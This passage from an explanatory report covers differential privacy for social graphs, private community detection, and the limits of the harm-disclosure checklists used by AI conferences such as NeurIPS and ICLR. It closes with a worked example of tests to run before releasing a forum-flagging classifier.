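
The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one edge can change the probability of any output, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions, which can be zero. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, an output that has a 10 percent chance when Chloe and Dan are not friends can have at most a 27 percent chance when they are. If ε is 5, the factor e^ε is 148, so the formula no longer limits that output. According to Cohen-Addad and colleagues, practical systems aim for an ε of at most 1.

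This definition protects a single friendship. *Local Node Differential Privacy* (2026) describes a stronger alternative, node privacy, which hides all of a person's relationships. The formula stays the same, but G and G′ can now differ in all of one person's edges. Edge privacy protects a whole set of friendships much more weakly, because the factors for each friendship multiply. With ε at 1, the probabilities can differ by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, for a user with ten friendships.

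Node privacy can make even a simple count much less accurate. Suppose the holder of the graph with 1,000 people wants to publish the number of friendships, which is 5,000. The usual method adds noise in proportion to the most that one record could change the answer. One edge changes the count by 1, so under edge privacy with an ε of 1, the published number is off by about 1 on average. One person could have as many as 999 friendships, so under node privacy with the same ε, the average error is about 1,000. The holder can reduce the noise by limiting how many friendships are counted per person, but then the count leaves some out.

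### Publishing a graph with false friendships

Randomised response is a simple way to publish a whole graph with edge privacy. For each pair of people, a program reverses the truth with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). If the two are friends, it removes the friendship, and if they aren't, it invents one. This is what happens on average to the graph of 1,000 people:

| ε | Chance of a reversal | True friendships left (of 5,000) | False friendships added | Share of published friendships that are true |
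|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 3,655 | about 133,000 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 4,763 | about 23,500 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 4,967 | about 3,300 | 60% |
| 7 | 0.09% | 4,995 | about 450 | 92% |

There are so many false friendships because 494,500 pairs of people aren't friends. An observer who knew only the size of the graph would give any two people a 1 percent chance of being friends. If the published graph shows them as friends, that chance rises to 2.7 percent at an ε of 1 and to 60 percent at an ε of 5.

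At an ε of 1, then, anyone in the graph can credibly deny any friendship it shows, but this helps only if the observer understands how the program works. A police officer who assumed every friendship in the graph was real would have about 133,000 false leads, and people would have to answer for friendships they never had.

The noise also makes it hard to recover communities. Suppose the 1,000 people form two equal groups, and one user has eight friends in their own group and two in the other. At an ε of 1, the program gives this user about 133 false friends in each group, and chance variation in those numbers obscures the difference between eight and two. Even an analyst who knew everyone else's group would place the user correctly only about 58 percent of the time, compared with about 99 percent at an ε of 5.

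### What private community detection achieves

An analyst can get better results by tailoring the noise to the question. *Detecting Communities under Differential Privacy* (Nguyen, Imine and Rusinowitch, 2016) compared running the Louvain algorithm on a noisy graph with building the randomness into the detection algorithm. Later researchers used numerical solvers to achieve strong theoretical guarantees, but tested their methods on graphs of at most 200 nodes.

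The algorithm by Cohen-Addad and colleagues handles much larger graphs. It never uses a single edge by itself, only the number of edges between a node and a large set of other nodes. One edge hardly affects such a count, so the program has to reverse far fewer pairs, and the necessary share falls as the graph grows. They tested it on artificial graphs with two equal communities, where guessing would place half the nodes correctly. With ε at 0.5, they compared it with a slower method that applies randomised response and then a standard matrix calculation:

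| Nodes | New algorithm: nodes placed correctly | Randomised response and matrix calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 66.7% | 98.6% |
| 15,000 | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| 20,000 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 30,000 | 100% | No result |

The older approach was more accurate wherever it could run, and its privacy guarantee was slightly stricter because it had no δ. But at 20,000 nodes it took 45 minutes, compared with five for the new algorithm. On graphs with fewer than about 10,000 nodes, which include most individual forums, the new algorithm needs so much noise that it is of little use.

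These artificial graphs were also much denser than most social networks. Each node had edges to about 10 percent of its own community and 7 percent of the other, or an average of 850 edges in the smallest graph and 2,550 in the graph of 30,000 nodes. *PrivGraph* (2023), which presents a method for publishing private graphs, used real networks in its tests, including a Facebook graph of 4,039 people with an average of 44 friends each and a graph of the location-sharing site Gowalla, where 196,591 people have an average of fewer than ten. The perfect score at 30,000 nodes is therefore weak evidence of how well the new algorithm would do on a real network of that size.

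All these methods assume that someone trustworthy holds the original graph. *LDPGraph* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead has each user's device add noise before it sends anything. The devices first report noisy contact lists, which the server combines into a rough graph. Each device then uses that graph to estimate how many of its owner's contacts know each other, and the server builds an artificial graph with similar patterns. With ε at 1, the gap in modularity between the artificial and original Facebook graphs was 65 percent smaller than with the best earlier method. Graphs with very different groups can have the same modularity, so this doesn't show that people ended up in the right communities.

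Accurate community detection is much harder under node privacy. Suppose Ana's friendships all change, so that she belongs with the football team instead of the choir. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the probability of any output can differ between the two graphs by a factor of at most 2.72, so the algorithm must misplace Ana at least 27 percent of the time in at least one of them. Keeping the chance of error to 5 percent would require an ε of about 3, and placing everyone correctly requires e^ε to grow with the number of people.

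*Near-optimal node-private community estimation in polynomial-time* (Marchis, Klopp and colleagues, 2026) proves that an ε proportional to the natural logarithm of the number of people is necessary and sufficient for placing everyone correctly in its model. It also presents an algorithm that achieves this without an impossibly long computation. For 10,000 people, that logarithm is 9.2, and an ε of that size would allow the probabilities to differ by a factor of 10,000. Cohen-Addad and colleagues consider values of this order usually unacceptable for privacy.

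### When a correct inference does the harm

Community detection with edge privacy hides whether Chloe and Dan are friends, but it still outputs a list of who belongs to which community. If one of the communities consists of dissidents, its members are in danger however well the program protects each friendship, because an accurate list could identify them to a security service.

Node privacy would make such a list unreliable, but it doesn't prevent harm from general findings. Suppose a study with strong node privacy finds that 90 percent of people who follow a certain union and a certain newspaper support the opposition. An official who sees that Ana follows both can infer that she probably does too, whether or not she was in the study. Differential privacy limits what Ana's own record adds to the result, but here the information comes from other people's records.

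This is deliberate, because a study from which nobody could learn anything about groups would be useless. The promise that taking part will barely affect the result is also valuable, especially to people who might otherwise refuse. But it doesn't help people whom an accurate result puts at risk. A smaller ε would protect them only if it added enough noise to spoil the finding, and then there would be no reason to publish it. Researchers therefore have to consider who might use an accurate result before they choose ε.

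### Controlled access, aggregation and withholding data

Researchers who want others to build on their work can limit access to a graph to people who apply for it. Narayanan and Shmatikov got one of their test graphs, of 5.3 million users of the blogging site LiveJournal, from researchers who released their anonymised graphs only on request. Controlled access keeps out casual users and lets the holder ask what the data are for. However, every approved recipient can try to identify the people in the graph, and the holder can't easily check what happens to the copies. A recipient's signed statement that they have deleted the data may be unreliable, as the Cambridge Analytica case showed.

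The holder can avoid making copies by letting researchers run their programs on the holder's own computers. Someone must then check what leaves those computers, because a model's predictions can reveal friendships too.

Aggregation means publishing totals, such as the number of friendships within and between communities. These totals contain no individual accounts for a program to match, and for large groups the noise needed for edge privacy is negligible. In small groups the noise distorts the totals more, but the protection is also more important. If a site published that a group of three people had exactly three friendships, everyone would know that all the members were friends.

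Totals are enough to answer many questions about how communities behave, but training a program like SubGNN requires the individual ties. Totals can also draw hostile attention to a whole group, such as the political community that stood out in the Bluesky study by Nogara and colleagues.

Withholding data gives outsiders the least to work with. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research that found this was generally the only effective protection for "anonymised" databases, and they argue that written posts need similar reconsideration. But posts make online communities worth joining, so a forum can hardly withhold them from its own readers. Withholding research data also prevents other researchers from checking the results or looking for groups that the method treats unfairly.

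Withholding a copy of a social graph can be worthwhile even where the original records are public, as on Bluesky. Narayanan and Shmatikov point out that a ready-made graph helps attackers who couldn't collect one themselves.

The choice also depends on what an edge represents. Narayanan and Shmatikov describe a published graph, with names removed, of sexual relationships among almost 1,000 students at an American high school. Epidemiologists can learn from such a graph how an infection might spread. But a classmate who knew about a few of the relationships might be able to work out others, and if the graph included gender, a single edge could reveal a student's sexual orientation. The case for controlled access or noisy totals is much stronger for a graph like this than for a graph of public follows.

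## Impact statements and checklists for researchers

Alsentzer and colleagues wrote their warning about SubGNN because NeurIPS, one of the world's largest AI conferences, required every submission in 2020 to describe the work's possible effects on society, good and bad. The rule lasted one year in that form. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, saw the rule as a new way to turn ethical principles into practice.

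### From a statement to a checklist

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate impact statement with a checklist. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reports that authors had asked for more guidance and more freedom over where to discuss societal impact. The discussion of harms also began to count towards the page limit. The organisers raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra space for societal impact, but a paragraph on surveillance now took up space that authors could have used for another experiment.

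Feng and Fan (2026) reproduce the current checklist wording in *GraphVec*, along with their answers. Authors must say whether their paper discusses positive and negative impacts, and the examples of harm include disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance. They should also consider what could happen when the technology works as intended, gives wrong results or is misused. A separate question covers safeguards for data and models with a high risk of misuse, such as scraped datasets.

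Answering "no" or "not applicable" to a checklist question is generally not a reason for rejection. Ethics reviewers can comment on a paper but can't reject it, though the conference's chairs can in extreme cases. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2021 NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds and accepted several others conditionally. The emphasis is on disclosure, partly because the line between ethical and unethical work isn't always clear, as NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) acknowledge.

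NeurIPS also requires authors to say whether they followed its code of ethics. Under the code, researchers should check local law before they collect or analyse bulk surveillance data. This offers little protection where the government itself conducts the surveillance.

The organisers of ICWSM (2025), a conference on social media research, adapted the NeurIPS checklist for their authors. The four leading security and privacy conferences increasingly require ethics statements but are still working out consistent standards, according to *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026).

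### What authors wrote and what they changed

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read hundreds of the 2020 statements and sorted the impacts and remedies they found there. Their study can show what researchers thought worth mentioning, but not whether writing the statements changed their work.

Later studies found that many authors put little effort into these statements and checklists. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) reports that researchers in that field often wrote no statement, or wrote one that didn't engage with the implications of their work. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) analyses 3,214 papers and their checklists from EMNLP 2025, a language technology conference. Nearly half of the authors did not adequately justify answering "no",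 and many checklists contained logical errors.

Such errors also turn up in graph research. *GRAPHREACT* (Yu, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to classify items in a graph by reasoning about them step by step. The NeurIPS checklist asks whether a paper describes any language model that is an important part of its core method. Yu, Kuai and colleagues answered "not applicable", on the grounds that developing the method had not involved language models. They may have misread the question, since the rest of the paper describes the model's role at length.

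Nishi and colleagues looked for changes in the research itself. They studied ICLR, another machine learning conference, because it publishes rejected papers together with their reviews. Reviewers there can tick a box to flag an ethical concern, and between 2022 and 2026 they flagged 2,498 submissions. The researchers found later public versions of 446 flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn, and compared each with the original:

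| Change related to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Changes of the last kind included removing identifiers, obtaining consent and restricting access to data. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so authors could easily treat it as one person's opinion. Only three of the 25 authors invited for an interview agreed, and one of them said peer reviews are "mostly to filter out papers".

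The 83 percent figure for no change in methods or procedures probably understates the effect of ethics review. The sample leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, as well as papers that they improved and got accepted the first time. Some flags may also have been mistaken. But authors may have made some of the 76 substantive changes for unrelated reasons. It still seems clear that a reviewer's flag doesn't lead most authors who resubmit to redo their research.

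Researchers have usually collected the data and run the experiments by the time they submit. Nishi and colleagues therefore propose an ethics review before the full paper, while the design can still change. They also propose that authors who resubmit a paper confidentially disclose any ethical concerns earlier reviewers flagged, so that those concerns aren't lost when the reviewers change.

### Graph papers and the direct path to harm

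Impact statements in graph papers vary widely, and the variation has little to do with how closely the work concerns people. In *Generating the Graph Gestalt*, Zahirnia, Sakhuja and colleagues (2021) built a program that produces realistic artificial graphs and had it imitate grids, trees and proteins. They still warned that network analysis could increase "control over network participants" and help to identify users through their social links. They suggested stronger privacy protection during data collection.

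Five years later, Feng and Fan answered the question about impacts with "There is no societal impact of the work performed." GraphVec converts graphs from different fields into comparable embeddings, so that a program can classify new graphs from a few labelled examples. Their introduction lists social networks among the uses of graph data and gives categorising users as an example task. Yu and colleagues did write an impact section, which calls the risks limited but mentions possible errors and bias in sensitive domains. They tested their program on academic papers and products, not people, but it can sort items in a graph it has never seen, using a list of categories written in plain language. Someone who wanted different categories would only have to edit the list, whereas SubGNN would need a new set of labelled groups. The program's accuracy in categorising people is unknown.

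In *ConGraT*, Brannon, Kang and colleagues (2023) trained a model on the tweets and follows of 8,721 public figures and used it to infer age, gender, occupation, region and US party. It reached an AUC of up to 0.986 for party, compared with 0.757 for a graph network trained without the tweets. They discuss the risk that the model could learn bias and toxic behaviour, but see no privacy concern because the tweets, the people and the sources for their traits are all public.

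That answer is reasonable for their dataset, but it doesn't cover someone who applies the published code to private individuals. Kertész and colleagues write that "public availability does not imply ethical availability", and they want ethical review to cover inference and deployment as well as collection.

*Niche Dynamics in Complex Online Community Ecosystems* (TeBlunthuis, 2025) groups 8,806 subreddits by the users they share. In the ethical statement, TeBlunthuis writes that the analysis exposes no individual and conceals the communities' identities, but acknowledges that the findings could help communities that cause harm. Elsewhere in the paper, TeBlunthuis suggests that managers of online communities could set up competitors to problematic ones. The ethical statement doesn't cover the possibility that a government could do the same to an opposition forum.

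One argument for short answers is that most graph research is far from any particular use. If every paper on a general method had to include a paragraph about misuse by authoritarian governments, those paragraphs would soon be nearly identical and few people would read them. Under the NeurIPS guidelines, which reflect this concern, authors should point out a harm only if there is a "direct path" to it. For example, better generative models have a direct path to deepfakes, but a better general algorithm for training neural networks doesn't.

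By this test, Feng and Fan could fairly have said that they knew of no direct path from GraphVec to harm, which is a much weaker claim than "no societal impact." ConGraT does have a direct path to harm, since one of its experiments predicts the political party of Twitter users. For cases in between, a paper that mentions indirect benefits, such as drug discovery or friend recommendations, should also mention equally indirect harms.

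A weakness of the test is that authors apply it to one paper at a time. The improvements on EM-USER, the gender prediction task, came from a series of general methods. Most of their inventors could have truthfully said that their work was far from any application, but together the methods made the profiling noticeably more accurate.

### The *Thorny Roses* survey and checklist

In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) present a checklist specifically about dual use in natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops programs for working with text. They began with a survey in 2022, advertised on Twitter, Reddit and professional mailing lists. Of 256 participants, 48 completed it. Most worked in academia, PhD students were the largest group, and only four were based in Asia or Africa.

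Respondents most often feared manipulation, such as disinformation, followed by the oppression of marginalised groups and surveillance by governments or companies. One reported asking, "How could a corporation or government use this to surveil people?" Although 77 percent considered dual use at least somewhat important to their research, only 46 percent thought about it often or always. Nearly a third (31.8 percent) did nothing to prevent misuse. The most common precaution, taken by 22.7 percent, was to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse. Only 37.5 percent felt positive about their institution's support.

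People who care about misuse were probably more likely to finish a survey about it, so the share who do nothing may be higher in the field as a whole. Respondents also rated how vulnerable their tasks were on a scale from 1 to 5. Information retrieval and text mining scored lowest, at 2.7, and surveillance was the only harm listed for that area. Some of these averages come from as few as three answers, but the low score is striking because the Iranian and Chinese agencies used Claude largely to search and sort posts.

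The checklist has eight questions. The first asks whether the authors have stated the intended use of what they created. The next four ask whether anyone could use it for surveillance, for military purposes, to harm or oppress people, or to manipulate them. The last three ask whether the authors used available resources to limit misuse, whether their institution trained them in this, and whether an ethics board reviewed and approved the work for dual use.

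Kaffee and colleagues call a checklist a starting point and advise other fields to check whether their definition of dual use needs changing. It probably does for graph research. They define dual use as malicious reuse that causes harm, but by harm they mainly mean violence rather than "sanction", which they describe as violence that those in power consider justified. If a court jails a dissident under a valid law, the case could fall outside this definition, although the question about government surveillance would still cover it.

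The answers also wouldn't distinguish one graph method from another, because almost any program that classifies groups could be used for surveillance and nearly every author would have to answer yes. Answering yes has no consequences. The questions don't mention social ties, people who have never posted, or groups that a program is especially likely to flag by mistake.

### Testing an imagined classifier before release

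The NeurIPS checklist is established practice, and the *Thorny Roses* checklist is a published proposal. The assessment below is only a worked example that turns similar questions into tests with suggested thresholds.

Suppose a research team has trained a program to flag abusive forums from their posts and a graph of their shared members, and wants to publish the code, the model's weights and the data. The team agrees on the tests and thresholds with an outside tester before seeing any results, because a team that has spent two years on a program will be tempted to move a threshold it has narrowly missed.

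| Question | Test | Result that stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| Who could swap the label? | The tester retrains the program on 200 forums labelled by political side and compares it with the best free tool | It makes at least a fifth fewer errors, or does as well with half the labels |
| What does a score for each user add? | Moderators judge 200 forums with and without user scores; the tester also tries to recover user scores from forum averages | Moderators do as well without user scores, or the tester recovers a score to within 0.1 |
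| Whom does the program wrongly flag? | Fluent readers identify 400 harmless forums in each political and language group, and the team counts the flags | One group's rate is at least twice another's, or a group can't be tested |
| Do ties alone suffice? | The team removes all text, retrains the program and runs it on 50 forums for critics, researchers and people leaving extremist movements | It flags more than five |
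| Who gets the weights and data? | The tester uses the files to guess whether each of 1,000 people belongs to a given forum, when half of them do | More than 550 guesses are right |
| Who may appeal? | In a trial on one platform, 50 forums agree to receive a false flag and appeal against it | More than five flags remain after a week |
| What would trigger withdrawal? | The team practises cutting off one recipient | The recipient can still use the program after 48 hours |

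Nearly any classifier can learn new labels, so the swapped-label test measures how much this one adds to what freely available tools can already do. The team should also list who has a suitable social graph and a motive to misuse the method, starting with the platform and any government that can compel it to cooperate. Because the test creates a working political classifier, the tester should use only data from forums that openly declare their politics and delete the model afterwards.

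User scores need a strong justification because they amount to a list of people. Even if the program leaves them out, readers may be able to calculate them from exact averages. Suppose a forum has 100 members with an average score of 0.420, and the average falls to 0.415 when Ana leaves. Her score must have been 100 × 0.420 − 99 × 0.415, or 0.915. If the program rounds both averages to 0.4, this calculation no longer reveals her score. Rounded averages can still reveal a score when an average lies close to a rounding boundary, so the tester should try many forums.

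Overall error rates can hide unequal treatment. If the program wrongly flags 5 percent of 3,600 harmless English-language forums and 10 percent of 400 Arabic ones, the overall rate is only 5.5 percent, even though the Arabic forums are flagged twice as often. The test also needs enough forums in each group to show whether such a difference is real. With 400 in each, the difference between 5 and 10 percent is 20 flags against 40, which is unlikely to be chance. With 40 in each, it is two flags against four, which could easily be chance. If a language has too few forums or readers for a proper test, the program shouldn't be used on it.

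The version without text shows how much the program relies on people's ties to judge them. If it performs almost as well as the full program, much of the evidence comes from members who have never written anything. If it performs badly, the ties may add so little that the team can leave them out, and the team then has no graph to protect or publish.

Code, weights and data carry different risks. Someone with only the code still needs a graph and labelled examples. With the weights, that person can skip most of the labelling, and the data may include the membership lists. The guessing test covers one kind of leak, so the team would also need the privacy tests for published graphs and trained models.

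Forum moderators should be able to appeal a flag, and so should ordinary members if it affects their accounts. They can do so only if they know about the flag. A platform can promise in a contract to notify them and allow appeals, but someone who downloads the weights anonymously can flag forums without telling anybody.

The contract should also state what ends a recipient's access. Grounds could include training the program on new labels, using it to score individuals, giving its output to a government without a court order, or failing a yearly repeat of the false-flag test. Weights that anyone can download always fail the withdrawal test because nobody can recall the copies. The team would therefore give the weights only to platforms that sign the contract, and publish the code if it passed the label test. A small volunteer-run site could find the contract too much trouble and go without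 the program, though it may need help with moderation more than Reddit does.
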